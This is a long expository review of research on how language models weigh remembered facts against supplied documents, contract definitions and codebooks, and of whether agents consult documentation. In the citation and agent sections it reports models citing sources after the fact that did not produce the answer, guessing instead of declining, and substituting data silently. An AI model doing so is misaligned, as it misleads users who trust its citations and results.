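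To test whether length alone caused this, they also put unrelated text about plant cells between the single sentence and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 29% to 93%. In the larger Pythia models, irrelevant filler works about as well as a coherent argument. Outside that family, the effect was inconsistent. The filler lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 in Ministral models, so length can't explain why coherent passages raised the share everywhere.

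Other fillers pushed the Pythia models back towards memory. One described the country in the question, with its capital's name removed, and probably acts as a reminder much as the Washington Monument does. Another listed true statements about other countries' capitals. With that list, the prompt looks rather like a data dictionary in which only one entry breaks convention, though Fouilhé and colleagues did not test dictionaries.

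All of these texts are artificial, and Augenstein warns that such tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Her group compared them with real web documents about disputed claims and found that the real documents rarely conflicted directly with memory. Models made more use of assertive, direct text and were less faithful to long texts. Both findings apply to documentation, because a codebook entry is short and direct but the whole codebook may run to hundreds of pages.

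### How well the model knows the fact

A model with no memory of a fact has no answer that could conflict with the document. This complicates the finding that larger models are more likely to answer from memory when a document contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues also found this pattern, with a correlation of 0.53 across all their models and question types. But when they asked the same questions without the false claims, the GPT-2 models, and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of a single book. These models had followed the false claims about authors because they had no other answer to give.

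Gaps in smaller models' knowledge only partly explain the trend for capital cities. All models above about 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of the capitals, yet the larger ones still followed memory more often. Such gaps may also explain part of the trend in Redefine, since a small model that has barely learned π is unlikely to answer 3 from memory.

When a document contradicts a fact that a model knows, the model is often more likely to keep its own answer if the fact is famous. In Xie's test, GPT-4 kept its original answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions when the prompt included one passage supporting that answer and one contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern by having the model answer a question first and then showing it a sentence that contradicted its answer. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6% of obscure facts and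 71.0% of famous ones, and Llama 4 Maverick switched for 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time in both groups.

If names behave like facts, the most familiar abbreviations should be the hardest to redefine. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that how often a country's name appears in ordinary text had a clear effect in only 17 of their 31 models, and not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Their word counts may also be a poor match for the text Qwen3 was trained on.

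Augenstein reports that text was less persuasive to models for facts that change regularly than for facts that never do, although one would expect models to give up outdated answers more easily. In her group's tests, whether a fact changes predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested for this by counting edits to each subject's page on Wikidata, an open database of facts, and found no effect. That result is weak evidence against Augenstein's, because the questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change, and the count covered edits to the whole page, not just to the relevant fact.

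The question matters for software, where function calls change between versions. Neither study tested code, but if the pattern holds there, models would be least likely to follow updated documentation for the functions that change most often.

### What the task asks for

Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. With the prompt "Based ONLY on the following document", all five models gave the document's answer almost every time. When the models were warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models mostly ignored the document. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave the document's answer.

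| Model | Document alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The last column comes from 100 questions and the others from 450. DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates how often it followed its memory, because in about a quarter of those cases it gave neither the remembered answer nor the documented one.

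These results are encouraging for the use of documentation, since a user can tell the model to follow the codebook. They also suggest that a model that defers to a document can usually still give its own answer. Gemini almost never went against a document by default, but did so nearly nine times in ten when told to.

The middle column matters for agents, which often write down an assumption early and read the documentation later. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said before had no effect, and it still adopted the document's answer 98.2% of the time. When its earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn, the figure fell to 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation alone. However, the model was also told in this version, but not in the first, that a new source disagreed. That might well make a model more cautious, so the experiment can't separate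 the two causes.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how often a model answers from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues kept a false claim about a capital fixed and varied only how the prompt asked for the answer. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A test that used only one wording could therefore have found that the same model mostly follows its memory or mostly follows the prompt, depending on the wording chosen.

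Later training also shifts the balance, but not consistently in one direction. The extra training that turns a basic Qwen3 model into an assistant reduced its reliance on memory by 12.7 points, averaged over six types of fact. The instruction-following version of Ministral relied on memory 20.9 points more than the basic version, so training a model to follow instructions does not seem to guarantee that it will follow a supplied text over its memory. The version of Ministral trained for reasoning relied on memory 5.0 points less than the basic version.

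### Memory heads and context heads

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, small components that pick out earlier words and pass information from them to the current position. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) traces conflicts between a remembered answer and the answer in the text to particular heads. The researchers used gradients, which measure how much a small change in one part of a model would affect its output, to estimate how strongly each answer depended on each head. They labelled the 5% of heads that most affected the remembered answer "memory heads" and the 5% that most affected the answer in the text "context heads".

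Both kinds of attention head sit in the middle and later layers. They send different information to the last position, where the model predicts the next word, and the conflict arises when the model combines the two. This suggests that simply switching off the heads that send the unwanted information could resolve the conflict.

Fouilhé and colleagues summarise later work, which found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Switching off a single head may therefore not steer the model reliably, and the effect of switching off several heads isn't simply the sum of their individual effects.

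*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) offers a mathematical account of why one head might do both jobs. The researchers prove that a two-layer model can perfectly recall stored facts and also perfectly copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word in the prompt. In their construction, the first layer passes along information about the preceding word, and the second layer holds the stored facts and the copying rule in the same weights, which they call superposition.

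They also show that ordinary training can produce this second layer from a blank start. If the prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, the layer promotes both Warsaw and London, and the model outputs the one with the stronger signal. The proofs assume a simplified form of attention and words whose internal representations don't overlap, so they show how a shared head could arise but don't establish that large commercial models work this way.

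Fouilhé and colleagues looked at where in the stack the decision becomes visible. They converted the output of each layer $\ell$ into word probabilities, as if it were the last layer, and computed

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{answer in the text}) - \log P_\ell(\text{remembered answer})$$

using the first token of each answer. A value of 0 means that the two are equally likely at that layer, and a value of 2 means that the answer in the text is about 7.4 times as likely. In all the model families, the gap opened clearly only in the second half of the layers, which fits the position of the memory and context heads.

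If the outcome depends on two signals of similar strength, a slight change in either could reverse it. That might be why a phrase like "Of course" can change the result so much, but this is a guess, because Fouilhé and colleagues measured whole layers and did not trace the changes to individual attention heads.

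## What happens when a model answers without having read the local definition?

When researchers put a new definition in the prompt, the strongest current models nearly always follow it, at least in simple cases. In ordinary work, the definition is often outside the prompt. A contract may define a term on page 2 and use it on page 40, and a search program may retrieve only page 40 for the model. Wu and Xiao retested Redefine mainly to prepare for another experiment, in which they withheld the definition.

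### The same question with and without a definition

Models drafted most of the questions for this experiment. Each has four options, and the right answer depends on how one particular source uses a term. The models under test answered every question without the definition and then again with it. The questions come from four kinds of source:

- A made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group (761 questions). Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a common word with its usual meaning.
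- CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts (6,529 questions, of which the tested model answered 1,500).
- The glossaries of 35 communities on the discussion site Reddit (1,391 questions). Gamers, for example, often use "tank" for a player whose job is to absorb attacks so that teammates survive.
- The documentation of a decentralised exchange, a system for trading cryptocurrency without a central operator (379 questions). Such manuals can give words like "pool" and "position" a precise technical meaning.

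DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6-astra answered questions on the made-up vocabulary, and GPT-5.6-terra answered the contract questions. Wu and Xiao used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6-astra for both Reddit and the exchange, and added GPT-5.6-terra for the exchange.

One of the contracts, between a manufacturer and a distributor, limits "Trademarks" to the trademarks and trade names listed in Exhibit A. A separate clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Suppose the distributor notices another company using a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A. Must the distributor report it?

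Someone who has read only the reporting clause has good reason to say yes, because a trademark is ordinarily any name or logo that identifies a company's goods, and manufacturers want to hear about lookalikes. The correct answer is no, because the duty in this contract covers only the names on the list. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. Another contract defines the "Term" as running from the signing date to a fixed end date. Until it saw that definition, the same model was wrong about how long the required insurance had to stay in force.

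As Wu and Xiao remark, the reporting clause gives no sign of the narrow meaning, but the capital T suggests that a definition exists, and a lawyer would look it up. The client who receives only the answer has no such clue. "Yes, the distributor must report it" sounds sensible and agrees with the clause the model read.

Ordinary document search often misses the relevant definition. When Wu and Xiao ran search programs over the contracts, the passages the programs returned included it only 29% to 44% of the time.

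### Familiar words cause the most errors

The made-up vocabulary gives the cleanest comparison because no model can have learned the local meanings in training. The table shows two models' error rates without the definition on the 456 questions both answered.

| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
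| Common word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The bottom row is the baseline, since its words keep their normal meanings and the errors there come from ordinary difficulty. Redefining a common word raised GPT-6-astra's error rate by about 32 percentage points over that baseline, while inventing a word raised it by less than 9.

Invented words were not the hardest for models, so unfamiliarity is not the main problem. An invented word has no usual meaning to fall back on, so the model has to infer one from the surrounding sentences, which often contain enough information to do so. With a familiar word, the model already has a meaning that seems to fit. The surrounding text still helps in that case, since models were wrong less often than the 75% expected from picking among four options at random.

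The 44.2% is somewhat higher than DeepSeek's error rate on the full set of 461 questions about redefined common words. DeepSeek got 168 of those wrong, or 36.4%, which is still well above its error rates for the other two types.

The pattern is much weaker on Reddit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was wrong on 34.3% of questions about glossary terms and 23.5% of questions about ordinary words from the same communities. GPT-6-astra's error rates were almost identical, at 14.8% and 14.3%. Perhaps GPT-6-astra had learned much of the slang in training, since gamers have explained "tank" in public many times. The questions may also have been too poor to show a difference, because many of the Reddit answer keys are doubtful.

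Based on these figures, people would do better to check ordinary words that a document uses in a special way than the strange-looking terms they tend to double-check. The ordinary words are harder to spot in a finished answer.

### Asking the model again

Users sometimes test an answer by asking the question again. This can catch random slips, but not a stable error, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

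Wu and Xiao measured how common stable errors are in DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model answered each of the 761 questions once at a setting that favours its most likely answer, then ten more times at a setting that allows random variation. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of those (41%), all ten later answers repeated the same mistake.

Taking the majority of the ten answers left 142 of the 229 errors (62%) uncorrected. The share was 65% for redefined common words and 43% for words used in their usual meaning. A model that misreads a term does so in most of the ten attempts, so the majority answer usually contains the same misreading.

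Voting may be even less useful than these numbers suggest. It corrected 87 errors, and in 61 of them all ten later answers were right although the first was wrong. Chance alone can hardly explain that. If the first answer was the model's most likely choice, no other option can have had a probability above one half, so the chance of drawing another option ten times in a row is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

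The first run probably differed from the other ten because of something besides random variation, such as unseen reasoning or another change of setting. A user who repeats a question under unchanged conditions might therefore see fewer corrections.

### Asking how sure the model is

If a model were less confident whenever it lacked a definition, users could look up only the terms on which it hesitated. Wu and Xiao tested this with a standard measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the warning signal is stronger for the wrong one, with ties counting half:

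$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the warning, for example how low the model's stated confidence is. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers with 90% and 60% confidence, and two right answers with 95% and 80%. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

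The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash without definitions. "Disagreement" means how much its ten repeated answers differed from one another.

| Warning signal | Common word, new meaning | Invented word | Common word, usual meaning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Low stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

When the word is invented, the model's stated confidence is somewhat useful for predicting whether its answer is correct, perhaps because the model partly detects that the word is strange. When a common word has been redefined, stated confidence predicts correctness no better than chance. The score of 0.46 doesn't show that confidence is actively misleading, because the 95% interval (0.38 to 0.55) includes 0.5, the chance level. But users learn almost nothing from "I'm 95% sure" in these cases, where the model is most often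 wrong.

Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports a confidence score with its answers, did only slightly better. Without definitions, its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.64 on both the made-up vocabulary and the contracts. Adding a short explanation of the term, drafted from the source, to the prompt raised this to 0.82 on the vocabulary and 0.87 on the contracts. Jev's confidence therefore became informative only once it had the missing information. Wu and Xiao note that the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement may not come from better self-assessment.

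It is possible to predict which questions will mislead a model, but only with the answers in hand. Wu and Xiao gave each question to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and scored it by

$$R = 1 - p(\text{correct option})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the small model gave to the right answer without the definition. If the small model leaned towards a wrong option, larger models often chose wrongly too, and $R$ ranked DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.85. When they sorted the contract questions into five bands by this score, GPT-5.6-terra was wrong on 1.0% of its sample from the lowest band and 52.3% from the highest. The score works at least as well for words in their usual meaning, so it measures difficulty in general. That makes it a tool for people who write tests. A user with a live question has no answer key to put into the formula.

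### Asking a second model

Another common check is to ask a different company's model. On the made-up vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 29%.

Checking DeepSeek's answers against GPT-6-astra's is more useful than the reverse. DeepSeek made 130 errors on these questions and GPT-6-astra, the stronger model, made 83. About 65 of these errors were shared, so GPT-6-astra was right on about half of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. Wu and Xiao counted how often both models were wrong, but not how often they chose the same wrong option. Two different wrong answers would at least alert the user to a problem.

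The overlap was 70% on Reddit, and 94% on the exchange when an error by either of two other models counted. These figures are harder to interpret because, when an answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong, which looks like a shared error.

### Where the definition comes from

Supplying the definition fixed most errors on the made-up vocabulary, as long as the definition came from the source. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer the 761 questions with each of three texts: the source's own definition, a paraphrase that a model drafted from the source, and an explanation that DeepSeek wrote from memory. For the explanation, DeepSeek had the term's field but not the source's definition.

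| Text in the prompt | Right answers | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Paraphrase of the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The model's own explanation changed many answers but improved almost nothing overall. A user might reasonably ask a model "What does Trademarks mean here?" before relying on its answer. If the model has not seen the definitions clause, it will probably repeat the usual meaning as a definition, which may look more authoritative than the answer did.

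Part of the gain from the source's definition may come from the model matching words that the definition shares with some options, without applying its meaning. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where no option stood out for sharing words with any of the three texts. Accuracy on these questions still rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the source's definition, but fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation from memory.

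Providing the definition helped less with real contracts. On the 1,500 contract questions, GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0% when it was given the definition. It corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the definition. These questions are harder on average than the full set of 6,529, because Wu and Xiao took 300 from each difficulty band. For the full set, they estimate an error rate of 13.2% without definitions.

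Contract definitions often depend on text elsewhere. "The names in Exhibit A" is no help without Exhibit A, and in one contract the exhibit needed for the answer had been redacted. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors and attributed 53 to the usual meaning still prevailing over the contract's definition, 39 to faulty questions and 35 to missing links with other parts of the contract. Wu and Xiao do not treat these labels as established causes.

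In a separate set of 671 contract questions tied more closely to the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the definitions' original wording and to 90.3% with a paraphrase. Supplying a definition can therefore correct most wrong answers when the question depends only on that definition. The eight-point gap matters for companies that give models a summary of their definitions, because a paraphrase can lose the detail that decides a case.

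Methods that make a model rely more on the supplied text do not solve the problem if that text lacks the definition. One such method, contrastive decoding, favours words that become more likely when the model has the supplied passages. When the passages came from a search program, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on 1,200 contract questions by 2.8 points. When the prompt also included selected definitions, it made almost no difference.

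### Doubtful answer keys and forced choices

Some answer keys are wrong because models drafted them. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each source. Both models supported the key on 18 questions about the made-up vocabulary, 13 about contracts, 5 about the exchange and 3 about Reddit. One of the two researchers then answered 27 of the 80 questions before seeing the keys. On later review they judged 14 of the 27 invalid or insufficiently supported by the source. One question listed the letters A to D as options but gave no text for them.

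These 27 were not a fair sample, since 17 of them came from disagreements between the checking models. Removing the 14 bad questions hardly changed the results, but most of the other answer keys have had no human review, so this is limited reassurance. The results for the made-up vocabulary are the most trustworthy, and the results for Reddit and the exchange are the least trustworthy.

The format also matters because the models had to choose one of four options. They could not reply that they needed to see the definitions, and they had no files to consult. An agent with the whole contract might have found the answer in the definitions clause, but Wu and Xiao did not test this.

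The results also don't show how often the problem arises in real use, because the questions were written to depend on local meanings. Existing tests suggest that many tasks don't depend on them. In one that asks models to extract clauses from contracts, adding definitions changed scores by at most 0.3 points. In ContractNLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a contract, the largest change was 1.1 points. The problem may never arise when someone asks what a clause contains, but it is much more likely when they ask whether a particular case falls under the clause.

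### How often current models guess

Current models differ widely in whether they can admit that they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many topics that lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model that always declined when it did not know would score 0%.

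Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2, so a model that knows a lot can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer.

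The rate is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Of the other 42%, it gave a wrong answer to 11%, or about 4.6% of all questions. So of the answers it actually gave, the share that were wrong was about

$$\frac{4.6}{58 + 4.6} \approx 7\%$$

If a model with the same knowledge guessed at the 50% rate, it would be wrong on 21% of all questions and in about 27% of its answers (21 of 79). An answer from the more cautious model is more useful to a user who can't check it, but that model refuses more often. Gemini 4 Argon was correct on only 48% of the questions and left roughly half unanswered.

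A model with a low rate on this test may still make the Trademarks mistake. AA-Omniscience measures what a model does when it lacks a fact, but a model that reads "Trademarks" in the usual way has an answer that would be right in many other contracts, so it may have no reason to decline. DeepSeek's confidence also suggests this, since it was somewhat useful for invented words but not for redefined ones. Wu and Xiao did not test any Gemini models, so it is unknown whether Google's more cautious models also make fewer errors of this kind.

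### Citations added after the fact

Many systems now attach citations to their answers, but a citation may not show where an answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may recall Berlin from training, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. That citation is correct but not faithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

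One test checked whether a model cites passages because their wording matches its answer. Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite sources, answered questions from five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The copied phrase adds no information, so a model that cites the passages it relied on should have no reason to cite that one. Yet Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited.

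Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and a stricter way of counting. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

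Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often the model would cite the passage without the added words. In one version of the test, they altered only passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence, so the citation rate without the alteration was 100%. After the alteration, 79% to 90% of these passages still had a citation somewhere in the answer, which means the added words did not raise the rate.

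In the main version, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 statements (about one in eight) on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. On a fourth set, with passages from the wider web, it moved for 2.9%. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models, chose the phrase differently and counted differently, so the gap is weak evidence of which model cites better.

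Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information, with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web passages. The test could have detected a change of about 7 points. However, the models had to work from five fixed passages and could not search as they had been trained to do.

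A citation that moves in this way is a poor record of where an answer came from, but it does not prove that the answer came from memory. The Qwen model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the added words are in the altered passage, so the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages.

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value throughout the passages, including their titles, and has the model answer again. If the model still gives the original value, the answer came from memory, regardless of what the model cites. *ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes one source at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change.

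Most published figures on citations don't measure whether the model read the source before answering. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Those percentages show how often the cited page supports the claim, and they would be the same if the model had remembered every claim and looked for the pages afterwards.

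For facts about the world, it may not matter much to the user how the model arrived at a claim, as long as the cited page supports it. With a locally defined term, the passage that supports the answer may not be the one that decides the question. A model that tells the distributor to report every lookalike name can cite the reporting clause, and a reader who checks that clause will find a duty to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The reader can see the mistake only by reading the definitions clause, which the answer gave them no reason to open.

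## Do coding and data agents read the documentation before they act?

Unlike the models that misread "Trademarks", an agent usually has files to open, so it can often find a missing definition if it looks for one. Researchers have read agents' traces from database queries, everyday programming and survey analysis to check whether the agents look.

### Guessing the names in a database

A database's schema lists its tables and columns, and a query needs their exact names to run. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand to see how three models handled databases and other office work. IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 each attempted ten tasks 30 times, with different names and data each time.

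Three of the tasks used a database. The agent had one tool that listed the tables and another that returned the full schema, but no instructions to use either first. It had 20 rounds to finish, with one tool call per round. The results table shows how many of the 30 attempts succeeded.

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
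| Six questions, same tables | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| One question, six tables, three of them irrelevant | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Granite usually wrote a query before reading the schema. In one pattern, it queried a table called `orders`, but the real name was `enterprise_orders`. The database returned an error, so Granite listed the tables and tried again, this time with a wrong column name. After the second error, it opened the schema and wrote a query that worked. In some failed attempts, it kept guessing column names instead. In others, it dropped the condition it couldn't express and counted orders from every region when the question was about only one.

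DeepSeek inspected the schema first in all 30 attempts at the simplest task. In 27 of them it also listed the region codes in the data before filtering by one. Maverick sometimes guessed instead, but after an error it checked the schema and recovered. Neither of its two failures on this task came from a guessed name.

A wrong value is more dangerous than a wrong table name, which does little harm because the database rejects it. If an agent filters for the region "SW" and the database uses a different code, the query runs and returns 0, which looks like an answer. This was the main reason Maverick failed the task with six questions. DeepSeek sometimes checked the status codes after getting a 0 but didn't check the location codes, which had caused the same problem. Some questions did have 0 as the answer, so an agent couldn't tell from a 0 alone that its query was wrong.

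Maverick did better when its mistakes produced absurd results. In one spreadsheet task, it assumed that the `AGE_YRS` column was called `age`. Its code skipped the missing column without an error and reported an average age of 0. This impossible result prompted Maverick to check the file's headers. It recovered from errors like this in 21 of its 22 successful attempts.

Reading the schema did not always help. In the task with irrelevant tables, DeepSeek failed 10 times, always because it multiplied a product's base price by `ORDER_AMT`, a column that already held the revenue. Granite and Maverick made the same mistake. A schema normally gives the names and data types of columns but not their meanings, so an agent that has read it may still have to guess what `ORDER_AMT` contains. That may be why the three models scored almost the same on this task despite their different habits.

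When instructed to begin with the schema tool, Granite succeeded in all 30 attempts at the simplest task, up from 13. It could evidently use the schema, but often didn't open it in time. A similar hint raised DeepSeek's average on the six questions from 15.9 to 26.3 out of 30. That hint also included an instruction to answer 0 if a company was missing from the data. DeepSeek had sometimes substituted a company with a similar name in such cases, so the gain doesn't come from the schema advice alone.

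These models are old, and Roig ran them without the extended reasoning that many current models do before they act. The samples are also small, so a score of 13 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 61%. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full set of tasks, while the original V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the difference to later training for agent work. If that is right, developers can train a model to inspect first without making it larger, and newer agents may guess less often than these three did.

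### What coding agents open in real sessions

Roig's tasks were artificial, and all the database tasks required the schema. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied 557 real programming sessions that developers had contributed to a public collection. The agents included the command-line tools Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Gao and Chen extracted 94,813 events from the sessions, such as opening a file or running a test, and used file paths to identify those involving documentation.

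The study found 3,033 documentation events, which include both reading and writing documentation, in 316 of the sessions (56.7%). In 28 of those sessions the agent only wrote documentation, and in 2 the events were unclear. The agent consulted documentation in the remaining 286, or 51% of all sessions.

The table shows what kinds of documents the agents used. "Consultations" are the 1,615 events in which an agent read or searched for documentation.

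| Type of document | Share of all documentation events | Share of consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Configuration | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| README files | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Schemas | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, tell agents how to work in a particular project. They can specify local conventions but can be out of date. The working notes are mostly plans and logs that agents write for themselves, so an agent that reads one may only be rereading its own assumptions. Agents consulted API references, which list a library's functions and their parameters, only 37 times in the 557 sessions.

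Agents mostly opened documentation without an error to prompt them. Of all documentation events, 70.2% were self-initiated and 7.5% followed a failure. For consultations alone, the figures were 62.5% and 9.7%. Gao and Chen assigned these labels by looking back four events, so they would usually count a consultation as self-initiated if the failure before it was more than four events back.

Across 2,034 failed tests, failed builds and tool errors, the agent's first response was to read documentation in only 5.4% of cases. More often, it first read code (31.0%) or retried the same action (19.9%). Reading code can be a good form of lookup, because a function's definition shows exactly which parameters it accepts in the version at hand, while an old manual may be wrong. Code is less useful for learning what a business term is supposed to mean.

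Agents also rarely tested their work soon after reading the documentation. They ran a test within three events of a consultation 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent visibly checked its code against documentation, though an agent could compare the two in its reasoning without making a tool call.

Gao and Chen could only observe files in the project and a few calls to documentation tools, so their low figure for API references leaves out manuals that agents read on websites, where many libraries publish these references. They also missed comments and descriptions inside source code. Some agent programs load instruction files automatically at the start of a session, so the model receives the text without an event in the trace. The true rate of reading is therefore higher than the measured one, by an unknown amount.

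Even a complete count wouldn't show how often agents skipped documentation they needed, because Gao and Chen did not judge which sessions required it. An agent fixing a spelling mistake, for example, has no reason to open a manual. The figures describe only what agents opened, in a sample dominated by Claude Code.

Comparisons between agents are also unreliable. Claude Code had a documentation event in 62.6% of its sessions and Codex in 37.2%, but some agents open files through shell commands instead of a dedicated tool, which makes these events harder to detect. One family of agents appeared to have no documentation events until Gao and Chen wrote a program to find file names in those commands.

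### Searching a survey's codebooks

In data analysis, it is easier to tell when an agent needs the documentation. Li and colleagues built LongDA from 17 US national surveys, including NHANES. They took 505 questions from official reports, such as the obesity rate among adults at different levels of education. The agents received the raw data and the survey documentation but not the reports. The documentation averaged 263,000 tokens, or several hundred pages, and the longest exceeded 735,000 tokens.

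To answer a question, an agent has to find the right columns, learn how their values are coded, choose the sampling weight and define the group of people to analyze. It then writes and runs the analysis. It can search a document for an exact word, retrieve passages that resemble a query, or read particular pages.

GPT-5 matched 69.2% of the published figures. The best model from another developer, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched 53.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came last with 12.2%. These models are from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5 scored 68.9% at its high reasoning setting, and DeepSeek fell to 47.8% in its reasoning version. Li and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding information in the documents, which extra reasoning doesn't supply.

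GPT-5's searches support this. It made 1,704 exact-word searches over 30 groups of questions, about 57 per group, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made 207. When Li and colleagues removed this search tool, GPT-5's score fell from 69.2% to 58.3%, even though it could still read pages and retrieve passages. Part of its advantage therefore came from knowing which words to search for.

In one published trace, GPT-5 was working on questions about obesity in NHANES. The questions contained no column names, but the model's first searches included BMXBMI, RIDAGEYR, RIAGENDR and DMDEDUC2, the exact names for body mass index, age, gender and education. It hadn't yet read the codebooks, so it had almost certainly learned the names in training.

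GPT-5 used the names it remembered to find entries in the documentation, then read those entries, including the codes for each level of education. It couldn't find the examination weight in an overview file, but then found both weights in the demographics codebook. It correctly chose WTMEC2YR and also searched for any rule about pregnant participants. It answered every question in the group correctly. In this trace, memory made the documentation lookup faster but didn't replace it.

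A model can only use this shortcut with data it has seen before. On a company's private database, it would have to search for "body mass index" or read the codebook from the start. LongDA's surveys are all public, so GPT-5's score may be a poor guide to its performance on private data.

LongDA also doesn't test whether agents would read the documentation without being told to, because the prompt tells them to search it and not to rely on their own knowledge. GPT-5 still recalled the column names, which suggests that such an instruction can make a model check what it remembers but can't stop it from drawing on memory.

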